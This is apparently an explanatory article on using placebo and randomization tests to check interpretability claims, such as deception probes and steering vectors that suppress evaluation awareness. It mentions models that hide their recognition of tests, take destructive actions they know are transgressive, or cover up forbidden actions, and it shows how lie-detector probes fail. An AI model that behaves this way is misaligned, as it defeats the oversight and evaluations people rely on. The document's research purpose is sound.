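# Placebo and randomization tests for interpretability claims about AI safety

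## What interpretability tools claim and how they can mislead

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Some of its findings now bear on safety, such as reports that a pattern inside a model stands for deception, or that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers can check such findings with placebo tests and randomization tests, which come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from associations. A placebo test repeats an analysis with one part changed so that the claimed effect cannot be present. If the result appears anyway, something other than the claimed effect can produce it. A randomization test repeatedly reassigns treatments, labels or some other element at random, then ranks the original result among the results of those reassignments.

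Interpretability tools need this kind of checking because they almost always return an answer, and the answer usually looks sensible.

### Networks and the tools for reading them

A large language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The list then goes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and combines the numbers it receives and passes a new list to the next. The multipliers are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the text. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

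A language model's weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Nobody writes in rules for grammar or flattery. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that networks learn their capabilities rather than having engineers design them. Developers can print out every activation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that activations are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers, even though they carry rich information about the computation.

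Several tools treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Moving in one direction in that space raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions. Researchers who use these tools hope that concepts such as "French" or "false statement" correspond to directions.

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input a network relied on most to produce its output. For a photograph that a network has labelled "dog", the usual method computes how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and makes the pixels with larger effects brighter. People tend to judge the map by whether it highlights the dog, but this compares the map with the viewer's idea of the picture rather than with what the network used.

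A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To probe for truth, a researcher might collect a thousand statements labelled true or false, record one layer's activations *h* for each, and fit coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. High accuracy on statements held back from the fitting supports the claim that the layer represents truth. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that a probe can extract information that the model carries but never uses.

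A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers usually build one from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a polite request and the same request put rudely. They subtract the activations for one text from those for the other and average the differences over many pairs to get a vector *v*. In a later run, they replace the activations *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so if the model becomes more polite, that alone is weak evidence that *v* represents politeness.

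A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to represent the activations of the model under study using a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature is interpretable. A researcher, or often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "flattery" or "errors in code". A reader who looks for a theme in a short list of excerpts will usually find one.

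Circuit analysis tries to identify which components of a network pass information to which others as it produces a particular answer. The result is a diagram, which researchers check by switching components off, or swapping in activations from another input, and observing the output. Anthropic published two papers on this in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in March 2025. One describes a method for tracing the computation behind a single response, and the other investigates the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model. But networks often contain redundant routes to the same answer, and Méloux and colleagues warn that several incompatible diagrams can then fit the same behaviour.

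### Why safety work leans on these tools

The easiest way to supervise a model is to read what it writes, including the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become less reliable. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability tools could also help investigate incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

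Developers already make claims about a model's internal states in the documents that accompany new models. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. It would be hard to tell from the actions alone whether the model was aware of this or just careless.

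Such a finding can affect a decision about releasing a model. If a new model behaves well in thousands of safety tests because it recognises them as tests, the results are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case against severe hidden misalignment on the company's own alignment assessment, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that turns activations into sentences in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated.

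One response is to steer the model away from that belief and run the tests again. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from a Google DeepMind team, uses their work as its motivating example of useful interpretability. Suppose the company in the example does the same, sees good behaviour again, and releases the model because of it. The second round of good behaviour is valuable evidence if the steering vector suppressed the model's recognition of tests. But if the vector only disturbed the activations, the model may still have recognised every test, and the company has learned very little about how it will act outside them.

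### The dead salmon

Brain imaging had a similar problem earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) repeatedly records a signal related to blood oxygen in each of many small cubes of the brain, called voxels. To find the regions involved in a task, researchers compare each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. They then compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the task had no effect on the voxel. They call a voxel "active" if its p-value is below a chosen threshold.

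Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, carried out this procedure on one dead salmon. In the scanner, they showed it photographs of people in social situations, alternating ten seconds of photographs with twelve seconds of rest, and asked it to determine what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling. They processed the scans with standard software, set the threshold at p < 0.001, and required active voxels to come in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity.

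Chance explains most of this. At a threshold of 0.001, a voxel that does not respond to the photographs still has one chance in a thousand of passing, so 8,064 such voxels should yield about eight false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or more than 99.9%. But the tests are not independent, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and the software blurs the image before the analysis. False positives therefore tend to occur in clumps that look like brain regions.

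A minimum cluster size therefore protects less well than it seems. In the later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum produced "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time. A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, many more than the salmon search covered.

Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests in two ways. The first was to control the familywise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the scan. The simplest method for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5% across 8,064 voxels, each voxel would need a p-value below roughly 0.000006. The researchers used a less strict method that allows for the similarity of neighbouring voxels. The second way was to control the false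 discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass the threshold. No active voxels remained under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

These corrections were not new in 2009. The major fMRI packages all included them, but many researchers left them out. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session had. The salmon made the omission hard to defend because everyone already knew the right answer. The same clusters in a living person's scan could have passed for a finding about empathy. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers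 think about correction in fMRI.

### A language model that has learned nothing

For language models, the closest equivalent to a dead fish is an untrained network. In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Méloux and colleagues used BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. This network has BERT's layers and connections but has learned nothing about English, including how to tell whether a review is favourable.

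They fed this network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens to get one list of numbers per sentence. They then computed the principal components of these lists, which are the directions along which the sentences differ most, and checked each for correlation with the labels. Several components correlated with sentiment. They also trained a simple probe on the activations, and it did better than guessing under cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on some sentences, testing it on the others, and repeating until every sentence has been tested. In a paper about the trained BERT, either result could have served as evidence that the model represents sentiment.

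The correlations, like the salmon's voxels, probably result from running many tests without correcting for their number. If a hundred unrelated components are tested at the 5% level, about five should pass by chance, and a correction would likely remove most of them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because its accuracy was measured on sentences that were not used to fit it and there may be no statistical error to correct.

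The probe is most plausibly picking up the words themselves. A network with random weights gives "awful" an arbitrary embedding, but it is the same one in every review, and the layers above transform it by the same fixed rules each time. Some trace of the word survives into the average, and the probe can learn from the labels that this trace goes with bad reviews. Méloux and colleagues give a similar account of another of their experiments, in which probes recover parts of speech from randomized networks. They say much of the information is already available in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. On this account, the probe correctly finds information about sentiment in the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed it.

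For this reason Méloux and colleagues regard the problem in AI as deeper than the one in brain imaging, where correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the salmon's apparent brain activity. They also collect reports of saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses producing plausible-looking explanations of random networks, so the problem is not limited to probes. Findings about trained models may still be true. The trained BERT may well represent sentiment, and a probe may read it far more accurately there than in the random copy, but the probe's score on the trained model cannot establish this without the random copy's score for comparison. Likewise, before a company acts on a result from a deception probe, or from a vector meant to suppress the recognition of tests, it needs to know what result the same tool would have given if there had been nothing to find.

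## How causal inference uses placebo tests and randomization

Anyone who compares a trained network with a random copy needs a rule for how large the difference must be to be meaningful. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), the statistician Ronald Fisher derives such a rule from a small experiment.

### Eight cups of tea

A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in an order set by dice, cards or a table of random numbers. She knows there are four of each, and has to pick out the four with the milk in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she cannot taste the difference, she has one chance in 70, or about 1.4%, of picking the right four.

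If she gets three of the four right, the result is weak evidence that she can tell the cups apart. Sixteen of the 70 possible sets contain exactly three milk-first cups and one contains all four, so someone with no ability would do at least this well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. Fisher includes the perfect score in this count because a rare result is unimpressive if chance often produces a better one. With twelve cups, six of each kind, she could make one mistake and still have a p-value of 0.04, because only 37 of the 924 possible sets have five or six right.

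Randomization inference applies the same steps to other experiments. The researcher picks a test statistic, which in the tea experiment is the number of milk-first cups the taster identifies, and then states a sharp null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on any unit. If *Y*ᵢ(1) is the outcome for unit *i* with the treatment and *Y*ᵢ(0) the outcome without it, the hypothesis is that *Y*ᵢ(1) = *Y*ᵢ(0) for every *i*. In the tea experiment, this means the taster would have given the same verdict on each cup if the milk had gone in at the other stage.

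A researcher normally sees only one of the two outcomes for each unit. Under the sharp null, the missing outcome equals the observed one, so the researcher can compute the score for every order the dice could have produced. These scores form the reassignment distribution, which contains one score of 4, sixteen of 3, thirty-six of 2, sixteen of 1 and one of 0. The p-value is the share of these scores at least as high as the real one. The weaker hypothesis that the *average* effect is zero does not determine the missing outcomes, because the treatment could still help some units and harm others by unknown amounts.

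Fisher relies on the random order rather than on making the cups alike, which he considers impossible. The tea cools during the experiment, and the cups vary in thickness. Even if these differences completely determine which four cups she picks, the dice give every set of four the same chance of being the milk-first set, so her chance of a match remains 1 in 70. But if all the milk-first cups had sugar and the others had none, anyone could sort the cups by sweetness and guess correctly half the time which group was milk-first, while the calculation would still give 1 in 70.

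When researchers apply randomization tests to existing data, the treatment usually was not randomly assigned. They shuffle the labels and assume exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, every rearrangement of the labels was equally likely to go with the data. This assumption fails when units come in groups. If five of ten classrooms get a new textbook, shuffling the labels pupil by pupil treats classmates as unrelated. The shuffled results then vary too little, and the real result looks more unusual than it is. Shuffling the labels by whole classroom avoids this problem.

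### How many placebos a p-value needs

With 40 cups there would be about 138 billion sets of twenty, so researchers usually draw some number *B* of reassignments at random. If *k* of the *B* placebo results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why one is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result comes from the same distribution as the *B* placebo results, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the *B* + 1 results. The probability that *k* or fewer placebo results match or beat it is therefore (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

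With *B* placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which occurs when no placebo result reaches the real one. This is 0.05 for 19 placebos, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. A test therefore needs at least 19 placebos to meet the usual 5% threshold, and with only 19 the real result must exceed them all. Correcting for many tests requires far more. For example, getting below the Bonferroni threshold for the salmon's 8,064 voxels would take about 161,000 reassignments.

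Phipson and Smyth wrote their paper because so much genetics software reported *k*/*B* instead of (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). With 20 placebos, *k*/*B* is 0.05 or less when *k* is 0 or 1. That happens by chance 2 times in 21, so a test that should give 5% false positives gives 9.5%. The error gets worse with many tests. If a study makes 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes that have no effect, about 30 genes will still get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple testing.

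*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the random arrangements all differ from one another and from the original. Most researchers allow repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too large but does not increase the risk of a false positive.

### Three ways to build a placebo

Randomization inference cannot show whether a result comes from the treatment or from something else that differs between the groups, such as sugar in only some of the cups in a tea-tasting experiment. Social scientists often face this problem because they study treatments that nobody assigned at random. They worry about confounders, which are factors that influence both who receives a treatment and how things turn out for them. Placebo tests are one way to look for the effects of confounders, and they have become popular. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón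 and Dafoe, 2023) found no mention of the term in seven leading political science journals before 2009, and more than 50 articles that used it in 2021 alone.

Their theory starts by splitting any estimate into three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error.

Like the main estimate, the estimate from a placebo analysis combines the true effect, bias and sampling error. If the change to the study removes the true effect, only bias and sampling error remain. A researcher can learn about the main study from this only if the treatment has no effect in the placebo analysis, and the placebo analysis is biased if and only if the main analysis is. These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because a drastic change is more likely to remove the effect but also more likely to remove the source of bias. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend changing as little as possible.

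A researcher can design a placebo test by changing the outcome, the treatment or the population (an interpretability researcher can similarly change, for example, the labels, the direction or the network). Eggers and colleagues illustrate all three with a 2018 study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Before Ukraine's 2014 election, transmitters in southwest Russia carried pro-Russian news across the border. Precincts with better reception voted more for pro-Russian parties, even after the researchers adjusted for district and distance from Russia. But reception may have been best in places that already favoured Russia, perhaps because someone had chosen the transmitter sites with that in mind.

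Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced the vote with placebo outcomes, which were characteristics the precincts had before the broadcasts, such as the percentage of Russian speakers. The news could not have changed these. If reception predicted the percentage of Russian speakers after the same adjustments, precincts with better reception must have been different before the broadcasts began.

Their placebo treatment was reception of Russian sports and entertainment channels. Precincts that received sports well were no more pro-Russian in their voting. This is reassuring if sports broadcasts do not affect votes, and if any bias in the location of news transmitters would also show up in the location of sports transmitters. Neither is certain, and other researchers have found that sport influences politics elsewhere. The test can also fail when the main study has no bias. If hills block both kinds of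 signal, sports reception will be correlated with news reception, and so with votes. Eggers and colleagues therefore advise controlling for the real treatment in such tests, which many of the studies they surveyed did not do.

The placebo population was Ukrainians who did not rely on terrestrial signals, for instance because they had satellite dishes. Among satellite owners, the quality of the news signal was unrelated to support for Russia. But satellite owners may be richer and more mobile than their neighbours, so a confounder that affects terrestrial viewers could be weak or absent among satellite owners. In that case the test would have shown no relationship even if the main result was badly biased.

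A treatment cannot affect an outcome that has already happened, so some placebo tests use treatments that come after the outcome. Burnett and Kogan studied whether complaints about potholes reduced votes for incumbents in San Diego, and used complaints from the six months after the election as a placebo treatment. Chen compared voter turnout among Americans who were awarded disaster aid and those who applied without success, then repeated the comparison among people who applied after the election. An effect is harder to rule out when the placebo outcome comes after the treatment. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce studied whether the supply of assault weapons from the United States affected murders in Mexico, and used accidents and suicides as placebo outcomes, but the supply of guns could conceivably affect suicides too.

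### What a pass is worth

Eggers and colleagues say that a placebo test passes when the placebo analysis finds no statistically significant effect, and fails when it finds one. Both results can occur by luck. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a failure when the main study's assumptions hold, and *p*₁ the probability of a failure when they are violated in some specified way. *p*₁ is the power of the test. If a researcher runs *n* independent tests with the same error rates and *x* of them fail, Bayes' rule gives

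odds that the assumptions hold = prior odds × [*p*₀ˣ(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [*p*₁ˣ(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ].

For one test that passes, the fraction is (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁). Suppose that *p*₀ is 0.05 and that the assumptions seemed as likely to hold as not before the test, so the odds were 1. If the power, *p*₁, is 0.8, a pass raises the odds to 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. If the power is 0.1, a pass raises them only to 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so the researcher has learned almost nothing.

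| Power of the placebo test | Probability that the assumptions hold after a pass | Probability that they hold after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 33% |

It takes 29 independent passed placebo tests with a power of 0.1 to provide as much evidence as one passed test with a power of 0.8. A paper with a long appendix of passed placebo tests may therefore offer less support for its claim than a paper with one passed high-power test, especially since the tests in an appendix are seldom independent.

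The formula also shows that one failed test need not be decisive. If three tests each have a power of 0.8 and one fails, the two passes outweigh the failure, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.4. Prior plausibility matters as well. Eggers and colleagues imagine an experiment that assigned treatment by coin flips and ended up with unbalanced groups. A weighted coin would explain the imbalance better than a fair one, but weighting a coin seems impossible, so the coin was still probably fair.

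They use the formula to guide reasoning and do not expect anyone to fill in every number. *p*₀ is usually close to the chosen threshold, but *p*₁ depends on the size of the violation, which is unknown. A researcher can still ask whether a bias big enough to explain the main result would probably have shown up in the placebo analysis. With a small sample, it often would not. Ye, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies*, give the same warning about small placebo populations.

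Passing a placebo test also provides no evidence about violations that the placebo analysis does not reproduce. For example, if the Ukrainian survey respondents misreported their votes, the share of Russian speakers in each precinct would not reveal it.

### Placebo laws and shark attacks

A study can be free of bias and still produce too many false positives if its standard errors are too small. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and the p-value usually depends on it. If the researcher treats related observations as independent, the standard error is too small and ordinary fluctuations look significant.

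*How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) used placebo laws to test a popular method for evaluating real ones. The method compares the change in an outcome in states that passed a law with the change in states that did not. Bertrand and colleagues took survey data on women's wages by state, invented laws that came into force in randomly chosen states and years, and estimated the effect of each. A valid test at the 5% level should have found an effect for about 5% of these laws, but the usual test found one for up to 45%. Wages in a state tend to stay high or low for several years in a row, so twenty years of data contain much less independent information than the usual standard errors are based on. One remedy the paper proposes, which works even with few states, is to compare a real law's estimated effect with the distribution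 of estimated effects for placebo laws.

The same problem is central to a long argument about whether shark attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in the 1916 presidential election. That summer, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. In November, Wilson's share of the vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the four beach counties relative to the rest of the state, with a p-value of about 0.01. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels attributed the drop to the attacks, which had emptied the resorts in high season, and their finding became a famous example of voters punishing a president for something he could not control.

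In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) suspected that coastal counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to shark attacks. If so, the original analysis, which treated the counties as independent, would have underestimated how often this happens. They gathered county results for presidential elections from 1876 to 2012 in the 20 states that have both coastal and inland counties. They then dropped every state-election with a fatal shark attack in the current or previous election cycle, which left 593. In each, they estimated how much the Democratic vote differed between coastal and inland counties, controlling for the previous election.

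They used these 593 placebos in two ways. The first was to check whether the standard errors could be trusted. If they could, about 5% of the placebo estimates should have been significant at the 5% level and 1% at the 1% level. The actual figures were 27% and 15%. This would have been a serious problem even if the placebo effects had averaged zero, because the original method underestimated the spread of the estimates.

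The other use was to rank the real estimate among the placebos. In 187 of the 593 state-elections, the gap between coast and interior was larger than the 3.2 points in New Jersey. This comparison gives a p-value of about 0.32 instead of 0.01.

The ranking is more useful but requires a stronger assumption. Fowler and Hall could conclude that the standard errors are too small by assuming only that if false positives are too common in the other state-elections, they are also too common in New Jersey in 1916. For the p-value of 0.32, they had to assume that the placebo estimates vary about as much as New Jersey's would have without the sharks. Eggers and colleagues point out that even the weaker assumption could fail, for instance if coastal and interior voting diverged often in the late twentieth century but rarely in Wilson's time.

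Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, reject Fowler and Hall's placebo test. They say the placebo is "a well-known drug". The Gulf coast of Texas is known to differ politically from the interior, and New York City from upstate, so their votes should sometimes move apart. Fowler and Hall also did not adjust for the number of coastal counties in each state, or for local politics, as the original study had done for New Jersey's party machines. Achen and Bartels argue that a critic should name another force that was at work on the Jersey Shore in 1916 and show that it explains the drop. They compare Fowler and Hall's kind of criticism to Fisher's refusal to accept that smoking causes lung cancer, which he based on general doubts about evidence from outside randomized experiments.

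This is a good objection to the figure of 0.32. Texas in 1980 is a poor comparison for New Jersey in 1916, and a ranking among more similar states and years might have given a lower p-value. But the objection is a much weaker defence of the original 0.01. If coastal counties regularly swing together, for whatever reason, they are not independent and the original standard errors are too small. By Achen and Bartels's own summary of the placebo results, a significant drop on the coast would turn up about one time in seven, when it should turn up one time in forty. Researchers still disagree about the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) revisits it.

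### Ranking California among the states

The ranking approach is more convincing when the placebos closely match the real case. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimates how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without Proposition 99, a large tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. No single state was similar enough for a comparison, so the paper uses a "synthetic California", a weighted average of other states with weights chosen to reproduce California's record before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

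This figure has no obvious standard error because only one state was treated. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure for each of the 38 comparison states, as if that state had adopted the programme. Those states are reasonable placebos because, as *Synthetic Control in Stata* explains, the data leave out states that had large tobacco programmes of their own or sharply raised their cigarette taxes.

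The test statistic has to account for the method fitting some states better than others. If a synthetic state did not track the real one before 1989, a gap afterwards means little. The usual statistic is therefore the average squared gap after the programme began divided by the average squared gap before it. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a tutorial, reruns the California study and finds that California has the highest ratio of all 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. The tutorial then drops the states with a poor fit before the programme, which leaves 19 placebos. California still ranks first, but the p-value rises to 1/20, or 0.05, because there are fewer placebos.

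The tutorial also tests a false start date of 1985, before the programme began. It finds a modest gap between 1985 and 1988, much smaller than the one after 1989. This helps to rule out that the method produces a large gap at any date a researcher picks.

The programme was not randomly assigned to a state, so the p-value depends on assuming that the states are exchangeable. It is the probability that a state picked at random from these 39 would have had the highest ratio if the programme had done nothing. If smoking in California was already going to fall unusually, in a way that could not be seen in its earlier record, California could rank first for that reason alone.

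### Negative controls

Epidemiologists call a placebo outcome a negative control outcome, and a placebo treatment a negative control exposure. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which Dow and others tested whether minimum wages and a tax credit for low earners reduce "deaths of despair" (deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide). They used cancer as a negative control outcome and college graduates as a placebo population, since few graduates earn the minimum wage or qualify for the credit.

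A negative control is valid only if the assumption of no effect is true. Smoking causes many diseases, so an epidemiologist studying its effect on lung cancer could mistakenly choose one of them as a negative control. They would then find an association and might wrongly attribute it to confounding.

If the assumption holds and the bias is the same size in the placebo population as in the main one, a researcher can remove the bias by subtracting the placebo estimate from the main estimate. Ye and colleagues simulated data with a hidden confounder and a true effect of 1. An ordinary regression overestimated the effect by 1.2, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Subtracting the placebo estimate removed almost all of the error, and 94% of the intervals then contained the true value. But they had designed the simulation so that the bias was equal in both populations,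 and the correction also depended on a good model of the outcome. When they left one term out of the model, only 54% of the intervals contained the true value.

Equal bias is a lot to assume. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, replace it with a range. Let *m* be the bias in the main estimate divided by the bias in the placebo estimate. Then

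corrected effect = main estimate − *m* × (placebo estimate − true placebo effect).

Suppose the main estimate is 3, the placebo estimate is 1, and the true placebo effect is zero. The corrected effect is 2 if the two analyses are equally biased (*m* = 1), and zero if the main analysis is three times as biased (*m* = 3). The researcher can then argue about whether a ratio of 3 is believable. The formula also allows for an imperfect placebo, whose true effect is not zero.

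### Placebo tests as rhetoric, and equivalence tests

Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, class placebo tests among the supplementary analyses that researchers add to convince readers of their main result. That purpose bothers the statistician Andrew Gelman, whose impression from many papers is that researchers use placebo tests rhetorically, to rebut reviewers' objections, and seldom as open-ended investigations. People can usually find a placebo test that gives the result they want, whether they are defending a finding or criticizing it.

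Gelman also objects to the common inference that a main effect and a placebo effect differ because only the main effect is significant. If the main estimate is 2.5 and the placebo estimate is 0.5, each with a standard error of 1, their difference is 2 with a standard error of √2. That is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the difference is not significant.

One reply to Gelman is that nobody needs to show that the two effects differ. The test checks whether the same method would have led to the same conclusion where there was nothing to find, and here it would not have. This reply has some merit, but the example supports it only weakly. The 95% confidence interval for the placebo effect runs from about −1.5 to 2.5, so the test can barely rule out a bias as large as the entire main estimate.

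Erin Hartman and Danny Hidalgo proposed a stricter standard in 2018. In an ordinary placebo test, the researcher presumes that the design is sound, and a small or noisy sample makes it easy to find no evidence against it. In Hartman and Hidalgo's equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the design is flawed, and the researcher needs enough evidence to reject it. The researcher usually decides in advance how large a placebo effect would be tolerable, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the placebo effect lies entirely within that margin.

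Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point either way. A placebo estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 1 passes an ordinary test but fails the equivalence test, because its interval runs from −1.4 to 1.8. With a standard error of 0.3, the interval shrinks to between −0.3 and 0.7, and the estimate passes both. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 fails the ordinary test because it is significantly different from zero, but it passes the equivalence test because its interval of 0.2 to 0.8 is within the margin. Equivalence testing therefore addresses another of Gelman's complaints, that placebo effects in real data are hardly ever exactly zero, so almost every ordinary placebo test would fail with a large enough sample.

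Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence tests a reasonable response to reading too much into weak passes. They add that researchers could manipulate these tests too, and that an imprecise placebo test is uninformative whether or not it is an equivalence test. They agree that researchers have an incentive to report only the placebo tests that pass, or to adjust a test until it passes. They recommend registering placebo tests before seeing the results, and they expect the placebo analysis to copy the main one as closely as possible, which leaves researchers fewer choices to exploit.

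## Stating the claim and choosing its placebo

Researchers need to decide exactly what their main analysis claims before they can design a placebo analysis that closely copies it. Interpretability papers often leave the claim vague. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the methods support. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The ambiguity still matters, because a placebo that is decisive for one reading of a claim can be irrelevant to another.

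In a hypothetical case, a company asks its model 2,000 factual questions. It uses the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) to tell the model to deceive the user on half of them and to be honest on the other half. Researchers record the activations at layer 20 for each answer and fit a probe on 1,000 of them. The other 1,000 are half deceptive and half honest, and the probe labels 92% of them correctly. The company announces that it can detect deception inside its model.

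To test this, the researchers need a precise claim, a test statistic that should be large if the claim is true, and a null model, which is a network or dataset built to lack the claimed structure but otherwise be as similar as possible to the original. The announcement could be read as making any of at least five claims.

| Claim | Test statistic | Placebo that could undermine it | Placebo with no bearing on it |
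|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read deception from the activations | Accuracy on new answers of the same kind | Shuffled labels | Randomized network |
| Training put the information there | Accuracy on the trained network compared with randomized copies | Randomized network | Shuffled labels |
| The concept is deception and not a correlate | Accuracy where deception and the correlate come apart | Honest answers that share the correlate | Shuffled labels, randomized network |
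| The model uses the concept | Change in deceptive answers when researchers alter the direction | Random directions, directions fitted to scrambled labels | Any placebo for the probe's accuracy |
| The probe will work in deployment | Detections and false alarms in real conversations | Honest conversations from real use | Random directions |

### Five claims from one probe

The weakest claim is that a probe can read deception from layer 20 at all. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows how much accuracy the fitting procedure gets by chance. With 1,000 test answers, accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so even a team that tried 80 layers and reported the best would seldom pass 56% by luck. With 50 test answers, the same search could easily reach 65%. Testing the probe on a randomized copy of the model is irrelevant to this claim, which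 would still be true if the probe also scored 92% on that copy.

But that result would remove the evidence that training put the information there. Shuffled labels cannot test this second claim, because a probe on a random network can also beat the shuffled-label baseline, as happened with the untrained BERT on sentiment. If by "training" the company means its own safety training, the right comparison is the same model just before that stage.

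Neither placebo can distinguish deception from something that accompanies it. In the invented data, every deceptive answer follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe that detected only the instruction could get a perfect score. It would easily beat shuffled labels, and probably randomized networks too, since a trained network represents its instructions much better than a random one.

Real lie detectors have this weakness. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that the system prompt alone reveals the label in the training data of several published probes. They had three models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' false answers with the same models' true answers under an ordinary prompt. Most of the published probes separated the two well. They then put both kinds of answer after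 the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one) fell from 0.90 to 0.33, where guessing gives 0.5.

They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a suspected correlate. In one, the model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will rank the wrong answer above the correct one, as all but one of the published probes did. Such tests only cover correlates that somebody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one probe scored almost perfectly on all three datasets but only 0.17 when the true and false answers shared a character's prompt, so some other correlate had probably misled it.

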